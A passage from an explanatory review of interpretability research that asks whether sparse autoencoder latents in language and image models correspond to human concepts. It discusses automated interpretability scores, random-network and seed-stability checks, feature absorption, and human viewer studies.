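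Many of the lost latents were still close to being active. In Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of those lost in the middle layers had been active in an earlier layer. At the noun itself, around 80% of these previously active latents had values near zero rather than strongly negative ones. So although a latent counts as either on or off, its value may change only slightly when it switches off. Mistral 7B was an exception, with strongly negative values for almost all such latents.

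The experiment didn't include human judgements of how much an adjective changes a concept. The researchers instead assumed that an adjective leaves people's idea of a shovel unchanged, which is reasonable for "yellow" but less so for other adjectives. A wooden spoon, for instance, is probably larger than the spoon most people would otherwise picture.

Some of the lost latents may also have had little to do with shovels. The noun comes right after "a" in "This is a shovel", but in "This is a yellow shovel" it follows an adjective and comes one word later, so latents that track grammar or position should change. The largest loss came with the first adjective, as this explanation predicts. Comparing "a shovel" with "the shovel", or moving the noun without adding a description, would show how much loss to expect from changes that barely affect the meaning.

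The main figures come from a model with only 270 million parameters, but the same general pattern appeared in models of up to 27 billion. Testing only one sentence template and one kind of change limits the findings more than model size does. The GPT-2 autoencoder keeps a fixed number of latents active at each word, so every new latent has to displace an old one and some loss is unavoidable.

### Closer agreement on word triplets

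Other studies find that language models match people's judgments much better. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) used 2,539 questions about which of two words is closer in meaning to a third, each already answered by at least 17 people. They took the word with the higher cosine similarity to the third as the model's choice, and counted how often it matched the majority's choice.

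In 15 instruction-tuned models (models given extra training on following requests), the best layer matched the majority answer on 77% to 82% of questions, while the average person matched it on 82%. A baseline that compared words using people's ratings of how strongly each word involves each sense and type of action scored 74%. Model size made no consistent difference.

As with the Levels triplets, the 82% isn't an upper limit, because only the majority answer counts as correct. The strength of a model's preference for one word over the other correlated only weakly (below 0.4) with how much people agreed. So a model can match the majority answer as often as a typical person does without having weaker preferences on the questions that divide people.

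These results are compatible with near-zero correlations for typicality, because many of the questions involve only broad differences in meaning, such as whether "binoculars" or "university" is closer to "telescope". If such differences were enough to answer 64% of the questions and a model guessed on the rest, it would match the majority 82% of the time, even if it could not tell whether a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Muttenthaler and colleagues' image networks had nearly the opposite weakness. They did best at category boundaries and worst when comparing very different things.

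Technical choices could contribute too. Linhardt and colleagues subtracted the average representation before computing cosine similarities, which usually improved the match a little. Shani and colleagues don't report doing this for their typicality test. Subtracting the average can change which of two words is closer to "bird", and its effect on their results would be easy to check.

*Cat, Rat, Meow* reports that most people thought "cat" was closer to "meow" than to "rat", but all the models without instruction tuning chose "rat". People also matched "dryer" with "lint", while the models matched it with "dishwasher". Linhardt and colleagues suggest that people sometimes judge by association while models more often judge by type, but they warn against drawing strong conclusions from a few examples.

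If the pattern is real, the training task could explain it. Language models are trained to predict words, and it helps to know that "cat" and "rat" fit many of the same gaps in a sentence. "Meow" often occurs near "cat" but can rarely replace it. The members of a psychologist's category can usually replace each other, so category lists may test the kind of human similarity that language models are best able to match.

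Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 models for similarity judgements instead of inspecting their representations. Each model answered about 35,000 questions of the form "Which item is most similar to x: y or z?" about the names of 128 THINGS objects. The researchers used each model's answers to place the objects in a 30-dimensional space, then rotated and scaled that space to fit one based on human choices. The best model, Qwen2.5-14B-instruct, explained 49% of the variation in the human space. Many explained less than 30%.

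Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of a good match, but it seems to affect a model's answers more than its representations. For Gemma 2 9B, it raised the share of variation explained from 18% to 44%, but raised the accuracy of its best layer on Linhardt and colleagues' questions only from 77% to 82%. A model without this tuning may arrange words much as people do but fail to answer the question properly. Clustering algorithms and sparse autoencoders work on the representations, so high agreement in a model's answers is only indirect evidence about the groups they will find.

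FastText, a simple word-vector model related to word2vec, also matched the human space notably well for its size. The match was better for objects that people consider typical of their category, so tests built from typical examples may overstate how closely models follow people. However, the human judgements came from photographs, while the models received only words.

A fairer test of typicality would ask people and models the same question, such as whether a robin or a penguin is the better example of a bird. Researchers could then check whether the models' representations give the same ranking as their answers. Word2vec and GloVe can't answer questions, but their vectors would show how much of that ranking is present in the training text.

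## Sparse autoencoders on trained, random and retrained language models

Bolik and colleagues compared words by the latents they share. Most researchers instead judge each latent separately, by whether someone can explain what it responds to. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have hundreds of thousands of latents, too many for people to go through, so language models usually write and check the explanations.

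### How a latent gets its score

Researchers run the language model on a large collection of text and record where each latent is active. They give some of these passages, with the active words marked, to a second language model, which writes a one-sentence explanation of the latent. They then give the explanation and some new passages to a third model, the judge, which predicts whether each new passage activates the latent. The automated interpretability score measures how accurate these predictions are.

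*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an early version of the test, in which the judge predicted how strongly each token (a word or piece of a word) would activate the latent. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, describe two versions that take less computation. In detection, the judge predicts whether a passage activates the latent anywhere. In fuzzing, the judge predicts whether a highlighted word in the passage activates it.

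*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of detection. The explainer received 15 passages in which a latent was active, mostly on "round" and "circular", and wrote that the latent responds to words for round shapes. The judge then received 15 new passages. Five use "round" or "circular" to describe the shape of something, such as a crater or the holes in a drawing. A sixth mentions the eleventh round of a racing season.

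Suppose the judge picks those five and leaves out the race. If the latent responds only to shapes, all 15 predictions are right and the score is 1. If it responds to the word "round" in any sense, 14 are right and the score is 0.93. Either way, the latent would pass as a clear concept of roundness. But an explanation that just listed the words "round" and "circular" would score just as well, because all five passages contain one of them. The test would need passages about wheels or coins that use neither word to distinguish the concept from the word list.

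The score also depends on the mix of passages, so a score of 0.9 can mean different things in different studies. A judge that always answers "none" is right 67% of the time if five of the 15 passages activate the latent, but only 50% of the time if half of the passages do.

### Latents from networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether these scores depend on what a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained SAEs on five versions of the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

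| Version | Vectors for the input tokens | Later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, but always the same for a given token | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Step 0 | Random, but always the same for a given token | The model's own starting weights, before any training |
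| Control | A new random vector every time a token occurs | Trained |

Each SAE was trained on 100 million tokens and kept 32 latents active at a time. Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 randomly chosen latents per SAE and also served as the judge, mainly in the fuzzing test. Heap and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the judge ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

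In many settings, the trained and random networks got similar scores. For the largest model, their curves overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the random networks' representations about as well as the trained network's. The gap in scores was wider for small models, where random networks scored relatively low. This fits a 2023 result by Bricken and colleagues, who found that the scores separated trained from random single-layer networks.

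The size of the SAEs could explain why the gap narrows. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the representation has dimensions, or about 33,000 for the smallest model and 262,000 for the largest. The Pythia models use a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger SAEs had enough latents for several per token.

The control supports the same explanation. Its layers are trained, but its tokens have no consistent vectors, and its latents were close to unexplainable. Latents from the random networks scored well without any trained layers, and in those networks a given token always enters as the same vector. A high score seems to require little more than the token's identity reaching the SAE.

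An untrained network preserves the token's identity without learning anything, because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the token's original vector remains part of the representation. The SAE can give the word "round" its own latent, and "the word 'round'" is then an accurate explanation that a judge can easily check. Random layers also mix in some of the preceding text, so other latents could reflect which words tend to occur together in the dataset.

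Heap and colleagues use a simple model to show why random layers need not destroy this structure. Suppose a representation is a sum of a few active features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions and z records which features are active. Multiplying it by a random table of numbers W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, so an SAE may be able to find them again. Real layers do more than multiply, and in simulations small random networks even seemed to add this kind of structure, since their outputs were easier to describe with a few active latents than their inputs were. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random layers mainly preserve structure or create it.

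### Are the trained network's latents more abstract?

The scores could be similar even if the latents are very different. "The word 'round'" and "polite ways of refusing" can both be accurate explanations, but only the second describes something a network would have to learn. To look for such a difference, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens:

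H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token t. A latent active on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. The latent for round shapes would have an entropy of roughly 1.5 bits on the 15 passages given to the explainer.

Entropy rose with depth in the trained networks but not in the random ones, where it was generally lower. This is good evidence that training changes the latents in a way that the interpretability scores do not reflect.

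High entropy is weaker evidence that the trained network's latents are abstract concepts, since the control also had high entropy because its latents responded to arbitrary tokens. A latent that responds to "bank" only in its financial sense has an entropy of 0, yet it depends on context, which a network has to learn to use. A more direct test would be to have people judge whether the words that activate a latent belong together, or to check whether the latent stays active when a passage is paraphrased.

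SAEs trained on random networks may also do well only on text. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess where SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that a rare word often stands for a specific idea, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare in the same way.

### Random parts inside the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model unchanged. An SAE's encoder determines when each latent is active, and its decoder holds the latents' directions. One baseline had a random decoder that stayed fixed during training, and another had a random encoder. In the third, called "soft-frozen", each direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction.

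The test set for each latent in Gemma-2-2B had 50 passages that activated it and 50 that didn't. For one common SAE design, the fully trained version scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen version 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues also used the SAEs to identify topics and edit facts in the model, and the soft-frozen version again did about as well as the trained one. They conclude that current tests can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

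Soft-frozen directions can still learn a great deal, so the comparison is less damaging than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start can reach about 0.6 with the direction it would have learned freely, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional representations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The interpretability score also depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and the soft-frozen version trains its encoder normally.

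Only the random encoder tests whether arbitrary patterns of activity look meaningful. It did much worse, but about 30% of its latents still scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. A fair number of random directions therefore received passable explanations, much as annotators in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study found patterns in random directions in BERT.

Korznikov and colleagues' other experiment used artificial data, so they knew which features the SAEs should find. They made each data point by adding together about 20 of 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others. Each of the four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common. If SAEs for language models behave the same way, their latents will tend to represent whatever is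 frequent in the text, whether or not it matters most to the model or to people.

### Retraining with another seed

A latent that disappears when researchers retrain the SAE is a poor candidate for the model's own concept. In another 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose retrained an SAE and changed only the random seed, which sets its starting weights. For an SAE with about 131,000 latents on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents appeared again.

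Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found a higher figure in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2, and counted a latent as recurring in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between. The two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, so neither 30% nor 75% is a general rate. The 0.7 threshold is also loose, since it accepts directions up to about 45 degrees apart.

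Latents that rarely recurred tended to respond to surface features of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their explanations, compared with 11.3% of those for stable latents. Explanations of stable latents more often mentioned phrases, grammatical roles or groups of related meanings. Removing stable latents also damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable latents are active less often.

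But an unstable latent isn't necessarily noise. Suppose one run finds three perpendicular directions, and another finds a direction midway between all three. The new direction has a cosine similarity of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with each of the three, so it counts as unmatched, even though it lies within the space they span. Locatello and colleagues' rotated factors have the same ambiguity.

In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the subspace spanned by one run's unstable latents also described other runs' unstable latents well, although the individual latents didn't match. Some overlap was inevitable, however, because the subspace has an effective size of about 60% of the available dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture around 60% of the variation on average.

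For the unstable latents, the region is more likely than any single latent to belong to the model. Recurrence across runs doesn't prove that the stable latents belong to it. An SAE could find a latent for a word in every run simply because the word is common, and Gerasimov and colleagues' stable latents were active more than twice as often as the unstable ones.

### Splitting and absorption

The dictionary size a researcher chooses also affects which concepts an SAE finds. Leask and colleagues argued in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) that no single size gives the right set of latents. Larger dictionaries add latents for information that smaller ones miss, but they also split existing latents into finer ones. For example, a latent for mathematics might be replaced by separate latents for algebra and geometry. All three are human concepts, but the choice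 of size determines which of them appear in the results as the model's concepts.

A related problem, absorption, makes general latents miss some of the cases they should cover. Jin and colleagues describe a latent for words starting with S that isn't active for "short" or "small", because those words have latents of their own. The SAE's training rewards these exceptions, though people wouldn't include them when defining a concept.

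Suppose the representation of "small" combines two perpendicular directions, "starts with S" at strength 3 and "small" at strength 4. If the SAE uses a separate latent for each direction, the usual penalty on activity is proportional to 3 + 4 = 7. A single latent that points in the combined direction reproduces the same vector at a strength of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the penalty is smaller. Training also favors the combined latent in SAEs that allow only a fixed number of active latents, because it replaces two latents with one. The general "starts with S" latent then stays inactive for "small".

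Interpretability scores barely reflect absorption. In Jin and colleagues' comparison of four types of SAE, all scored about 0.93, while their absorption rates ranged from 0.04 to 0.19. A judge given the description "words starting with S" will wrongly expect the feature to activate on "short" and "small", but a test with a handful of random passages will rarely contain either word.

### Do latents form hierarchies?

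People can think of the same thing at several levels, such as robin, bird and animal. If latents worked like this, a general latent would stay active whenever a more specific one was. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested six types of SAE for this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* Their SAEs were trained on image representations, but absorption works the same way in these SAEs.

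They linked latents into parents and children according to how often one was active when the other was. Their checks included whether children were more specific than their parents, and whether a parent such as "tennis" was at least as active as its child "tennis racket". Most of the hierarchies had only two levels. The exception was the hierarchy from an SAE trained to reconstruct its input with several different numbers of active latents, where about a third of the latents were at a depth of three or more.

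Absorption remained a problem even when parent and child were both active, because their activation strengths were often poorly related. Building a hierarchy into the SAE kept parents and children active together, but the children were usually no more specific than their parents.

Some of the better hierarchies still differed from human ones. One put angels under birds, presumably because both have wings. Another, from a network trained on captions, put swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under "pool". People know that billiards and swimming share only a word, but training on captions can lead a network to group them. No people judged the hierarchies, and the measure of latent specificity used another network's image similarities, so the scores don't measure how well the hierarchies match human ones.

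### How far people and language models agree

Automated scores can replace human judgement only if the automated judge agrees with people. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) compared GPT-4o's interpretability ratings of 100 latents, on a scale from 1 to 5, with those of human annotators. Most of the ratings differed by less than two points. This is a lenient test of agreement, because two people choosing whole numbers at random would also differ by less than two points 52% of the time.

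Jin and colleagues' comparison of human annotators with GPT-5-mini is more informative. Three annotators each read the activating passages for 30 latents, wrote their own explanations and made 15 predictions per latent. On average, their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time. But the correlation between the human and machine scores for the latents averaged only 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators.

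The two figures are compatible because the latents' scores were probably close together. Each annotator disagreed with GPT-5-mini on about 12 of 450 predictions. Changing one prediction changes a latent's score by 1/15, or about 0.07, and the average score for SAEs like these was about 0.92. If most latents score between 0.87 and 1, a few disagreements can change their order. GPT-5-mini is thus a good stand-in for a person making individual predictions, but less reliable for ranking well-explained latents.

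Paulo and Belrose avoided explanations by adapting the intruder test from topic models. A person or language model saw five passages and tried to pick the one that didn't activate the latent. People were right 65% of the time across 56 latents from a small language model, compared with 20% for guessing. Their accuracy rose to 78% on the passages that activated the latents most strongly. They scored below 30% on about one latent in seven.

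Human scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, and on a smaller set of 40 latents, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87. These correlations are probably higher than Jin and colleagues' partly because the latents varied more in how easy they were to interpret, from hopeless to obvious. The human judges were the researchers, and the comparison between two people used only three to five questions per latent, so other people might agree less.

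Paulo and Belrose also tested whether a latent means the same thing at every activation strength. They gave Llama 3.1 70B four passages that activated a latent very strongly and one that activated it weakly, and the model identified the weak one 51% of the time. This should have been hard if the latent only marked whether a concept was present. An explanation that fits the strongest examples may therefore not fit the rest, as Oikarinen and colleagues found for image networks.

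People who overlook the same kinds of patterns can also agree on a wrong description of a latent. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), annotators often described latents by topic, such as text about politics, and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns.

Scores also depend on which language model explains the latents and which one judges the explanations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used two models and swapped their roles. In one comparison on GPT-2, the 100 latents whose removal did the most damage had an AUROC of 0.470 when Qwen explained and Mistral judged, and 0.665 when the roles were reversed. For 100 random latents, the AUROCs were 0.727 and 0.715.

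### What activates a latent and what it does

As with BERT's neurons, even an explanation that everyone accepts describes only when a latent is active, not whether the model uses it. In Heap and colleagues' random networks, a judge can accurately apply the latents' explanations, but the networks have learned no task for which they could use a concept.

In trained models, a latent can influence the output in a way that its label doesn't suggest. *From Input to Output* used an automated system to describe what activated each latent in Gemma-2-2B and which words became more likely when the latent's activity was increased. Both descriptions passed the researchers' tests for 215 latents. For 29.3% of these, the input and output had the same meaning. For example, one latent responded to words for building materials and made "mortar" and "limestone" more likely. For another 63.7%, the meanings were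 different but related. One such latent responded to "tourism" and made the names of destinations such as Malibu more likely.

The researchers found no connection for the remaining 7%. One latent responded to "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". Annotators who saw only the activating passages would probably agree that it represents progress and would have no reason to expect its effect on spelling and style.

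Two experts in SAEs separately reviewed the descriptions of 40 latents. They agreed on 92.5% when deciding whether the proposed link between input and output was plausible (chance-corrected kappa 0.826), but on only 70% when classifying the link as the same meaning, a related meaning or no connection (kappa 0.576). Kappa allows for the second task having three choices instead of two, so it seems easier to agree that a link is plausible than to agree on what kind of link it is. The percentages for the 215 latents are therefore only approximate.

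The evidence is mixed on whether latents that are important to a model's behaviour are easier to explain. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, crowdworkers rated the interpretability of latents from 0 to 100. Random latents averaged 52.8, while latents that contributed to the model's behaviour on two tasks averaged 62.3 and 81.5. In the GPT-2 comparison above, however, the latents that did the most damage when removed were harder to explain than random ones, especially with Qwen as the explainer.

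If latents correspond to concepts the model uses, they should also make those concepts easier to detect. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. They trained simple classifiers on the latents most relevant to each task and compared them with standard classifiers trained on the original representations. For each task, they then selected the method that did best on a separate set of examples. They selected the latents for only 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than when latents were not an option. Latents also brought no consistent benefit when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong.

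One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The eight most relevant latents included one for mentions of living rooms and one for materials used in scientific experiments. On sentences unlike those in the training data, the classifier did slightly better with the living-room latent alone than with all eight. People had chosen the categories for all 113 tasks, so the results mainly show that latents are no better than the original representations at capturing human distinctions. The model could still be using concepts that none of these datasets label.

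## Sparse autoencoders on image models, checked against labels and viewers

To interpret a latent in an image network, somebody has only a set of pictures and must work out what they share, whereas a judge can read the word that activates a language-model latent. Researchers have compared image latents with labels that people had already given the pictures, and have tested whether viewers can tell what activates each latent.

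### Matching latents to labels

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) checked SAEs against labels. They trained the SAEs on representations from CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone. The labels came from CUB, a set of bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes such as bill shape, and COCO, a set of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object.

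For each attribute, the researchers looked for latents that are active on the pictures with that attribute and inactive on the rest. They scored the fit by

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

P is the share of the latent's pictures that have the attribute, and R is the share of the attribute's pictures on which the latent is active. F₁ weights P and R equally, while F₀.₅ gives more weight to P.

Suppose photographs 1 to 4 out of ten show a striped breast, and an SAE has these three latents:

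| Latent | Active on photographs | F₁ | F₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| B | 1–7 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| C | 3, 4, 5 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

B has the highest F₁ of any single latent, but Klotz and colleagues' method builds a group of latents. It takes A first, because A has the highest F₀.₅, and sets aside photographs 1 and 2. It then adds C, which best fits the remaining two. The group counts as active whenever A or C is, so it covers photographs 1 to 5 and has an F₁ of 0.89. The method stops when another latent would not raise F₁ or, in the main experiments, when the group has three latents.

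Groups of latents matched the labels better than single latents for all four types of SAE tested. When the researchers allowed up to 20 latents per group, the groups for half of the bird attributes had five or fewer. Larger dictionaries offer more chances of an accidental match, so the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Every type still scored well below simple classifiers trained on the labels, so the representations contain information about the attributes that the SAEs don't isolate.

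### Changing one thing in the picture

A latent can match a label because it responds to something that usually appears with the labeled object. The four pictures that most strongly activated a latent matched to "sports ball" all showed tennis, but one had no visible ball. To tell whether the latent responds to the ball or the tennis court, researchers need pictures that differ only in the ball.

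Klotz and colleagues made such pairs with an image-editing model. In 2,933 pairs, one attribute of a bird changes, such as its breast pattern from solid to striped. In another 2,534, one kind of object disappears from a scene. They checked every scene pair by eye, but only the bird pairs that a classifier had flagged. A blind recheck suggests that about 10% of the unflagged bird edits were faulty.

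They scored the SAEs' responses by

T = Δ(added) − Δ(removed)

where each Δ is the average change in whether the matched group is active, counting on as 1 and off as 0. Suppose the edits replace solid breasts with striped ones. If the "striped" group switches on in 50% of pairs and off in 10%, Δ(added) is 0.4. If the "solid" group switches off in 70% and never switches on, Δ(removed) is −0.7, and T is 1.1 out of a possible 2. For scenes, where objects are only removed, the maximum is 1.

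The researchers tested dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents. The results for CLIP were:

| Type of SAE | Match to bird attributes | Response to bird edits | Response to object removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK (keeps the 32 strongest latents per picture) | Best at 2,048 latents | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Falls at large sizes |
| BatchTopK (keeps 32 per picture on average) | Best at 512, then falls | Follows the match closely | Falls at large sizes |
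| Matryoshka (nested dictionaries) | Best at 256, then falls | Follows the match closely | Best at 2,048 |
| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each latent) | Best at 4,096 | Roughly stable | Falls only at 4,096 |

Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, because larger ones can match the labels better but respond less cleanly when the labelled thing changes. This is clearest in the TopK results for birds. But with DINOv2 the declines were mostly milder, and Matryoshka's response to bird edits kept improving up to the largest size.

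For birds, overfitting may be part of the problem. CUB has only about 6,000 training photographs, and the SAE was trained on a single vector from each. Larger BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries were worse at reconstructing new bird pictures. On COCO, larger dictionaries reconstructed new pictures better but still tended to respond less cleanly to edits, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation. The limit of three latents per group could also contribute. If a large dictionary splits "umbrella" into ten latents, an edit may change one outside the group.

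The matched groups also switched on or off when an edit left their attribute unchanged, in 12% of cases for scenes and 21% for birds. The rate for birds is high for latent groups that supposedly each represent a particular attribute, though Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low. Faulty edits probably explain some of the switching. Latents shared between attributes may explain some too, such as one for yellow that belongs to the groups for both "yellow throat" and "yellow crown".

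### What a list of attributes can't credit

Labels can make a good latent look bad. Of the four strongest pictures for a group matched to "orange upperparts", three counted as errors because the orange was on the bird's underside. Anyone looking at the four pictures would say the group responds to orange birds. In another case, the label was wrong about a visibly striped breast.

Matching latents against a fixed list also misses concepts that the list leaves out. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some of the unmatched latents represent backgrounds or simple visual properties. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, provide two examples from the same collection of bird photographs. They asked people what activated two latents from an SAE trained on DINOv2's representations, and most recognised tree branches for one and water for the other.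 CUB's attributes describe only the birds, so none of them could be a good label for either latent.

The survey was part of an attempt to adapt automated interpretability scores to pictures. Chiaburu and colleagues divided each picture into 16 squares and had one model caption every square. A language model then used the captions to explain and predict each latent's activity. Its predictions were scored by their correlation with the actual activity, as in the early tests on text. People did the same task by looking at the pictures, and the 16 who gave usable answers averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, compared with the language model's 0.66 and 0.88.

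Across 14 pictures, the human and machine scores had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This is weak evidence that the automated score can replace viewers, especially since both latents had obvious themes.

The researchers then compared this score with other common measures across 27 combinations of network, SAE type and picture collection. It didn't correlate strongly with any of them, and they conclude that no single measure is enough. One of the other measures, the monosemanticity score, is supposed to show whether a latent responds to similar pictures:

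MS = [1 / (n(n − 1))] Σ aᵢ aₗ Sᵢₗ

The sum covers all pairs of different pictures, where aᵢ is the latent's activity on picture i, scaled from 0 to 1, and Sᵢₗ is the similarity of pictures i and l. The formula gives low scores to latents that are rarely active. For example, a latent that is fully active on ten nearly identical pictures out of 1,000 and inactive on the rest scores only about 0.00009, even though few latents could be more consistent.

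The 27 combinations also varied less than their number suggests. The three SAE types had about 50%, 20% and 0.8% of their latents active, so any correlation with sparsity mostly reflects differences between three designs. An SAE with half its latents active is hardly sparse, and that alone may make its latents hard for people to understand.

### Asking viewers where and what

Colin and colleagues ran a much larger test with viewers. They compared SAE latents from six networks: two trained on category labels, two on captions and two on pictures alone. For each of 559 ImageNet pictures, they chose the three latents that contributed most to recognising what the picture showed. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different latents per network.

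Viewers saw nine pictures that strongly activated a latent, heat maps showing where it was active, and an image generated to activate it. In one task, they clicked where they expected the latent to be active in a new picture. In the other, they described the latent in words and rated their confidence. People could not succeed at either task by eliminating a wrong answer. The researchers recruited about 440 people online and analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed their checks.

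The pointing score depends on how active the latent is at the clicked spot compared with the rest of the picture. A click on a spot with average activity scores 50, and a click on the most active spot scores 100. For example, if the average activity is higher than that of 60% of the picture's pixels, a click on a pixel more active than 90% of them scores 50 + 50 × (0.9 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or 87.5.

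The researchers used CLIP to score how well each description fitted the most active parts of the nine pictures (a mismatched description would average 0.19). They also used a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions were.

| Network | Learned from | Pointing | Fit of description | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
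| ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

Colin and colleagues conclude that newer general-purpose networks are less interpretable than a label-trained network of the same size. Viewers were most confident about DINOv2's latents but pointed least accurately and agreed least about them, so confidence is a poor substitute for testing what people understood.

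The choice of pictures and latents may have favoured the label-trained networks, because the pictures came from ImageNet and the latents were the ones most useful for recognising its categories. The size of the gap also depends on how the heat maps are made. When the researchers scored the same clicks with another method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP.

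Models that were better at recognising or outlining objects did not tend to be more interpretable. The best predictor of interpretability was how concentrated a latent's activity was within a picture, which had a rank correlation of 0.91 with pointing scores. Viewers can more easily tell what a latent responds to when it is active only on a turtle's eye than when it is active across half the scene. DINOv3's training encourages local features, which may explain its lead over DINOv2.

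Colin and colleagues distinguish understanding a latent from matching it to a known concept. They criticise scoring units by their overlap with labelled image regions, because this can find only the concepts that have labels. They also argue that a network can resemble people without having features that people understand. The networks that relied on the same parts of a picture as people did were no easier to interpret (0.14), nor were those that better matched people's judgements of fine visual differences. But the study covered only six networks, so it could have missed a moderate relationship. It also didn't score the same latents against labels, so it gives only indirect evidence that being understandable to people differs from matching a label.

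### Both standards on the same latents

Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*. To find out whether different networks share concepts, they trained SAEs on several networks together so that a latent with a given number would mean the same thing in each.

The label test trains a classifier to recognise an ImageNet category from a few latents in one network, then applies it unchanged to the same-numbered latents in another network. If the latents correspond, the classifier should still work.

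Eight colleagues and relatives of the researchers completed a total of 2,063 trials of the viewer test. In each trial, they saw pictures that strongly activated a latent in one network, then chose which of two other sets of pictures came from its counterpart in another network and which came from a random latent. They chose correctly 66.5% of the time when the classifier had transferred well (over 90% accuracy) and 58.6% when it had transferred badly (under 20%). For SAEs trained separately, whose latents are numbered arbitrarily, they scored 51.7%, about chance.

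Labels and viewers therefore agree only loosely. Assuming that people guessed whenever they didn't recognise the counterpart, they recognised it in about 33% of the cases that passed the label test and 17% of those that failed. Some of the latents that failed must have had a visible similarity that the ImageNet categories didn't capture. Some that passed may have looked unrelated because the classifier can combine several latents, whereas viewers saw pictures for only one.

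The study also shows that two networks can share information without sharing latents. Dhimoila and colleagues trained one set of SAEs to translate between networks, using the latents active in one to rebuild the other's representation. These SAEs scored 0.73 for translation but only 0.22 for whether latents with the same number carried the same information. Training them to also activate the same latents for the same picture raised the second score to 0.62.

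Another version of the training reached 0.80 using matched pictures for only 1% of the data. So little matching would hardly be enough if the networks had little in common. But because the training rewards shared latents, finding the same latent in both networks is weaker evidence of a shared concept than finding it in each network independently.

### Do captions supply the human concepts?

In Colin and colleagues' table, the two networks trained on captions averaged 75.6 at pointing, and the two trained on pictures alone averaged 75.3. Both pairs averaged 0.26 for the fit of descriptions. These averages don't support the idea that training on captions makes latents more recognisable, which might be expected because people write captions in terms of their own concepts. Results for individual networks vary more. At pointing, caption-trained CLIP leads DINOv2 by almost nine points, but DINOv3,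 which learned without captions, leads caption-trained SigLIP by about eight.

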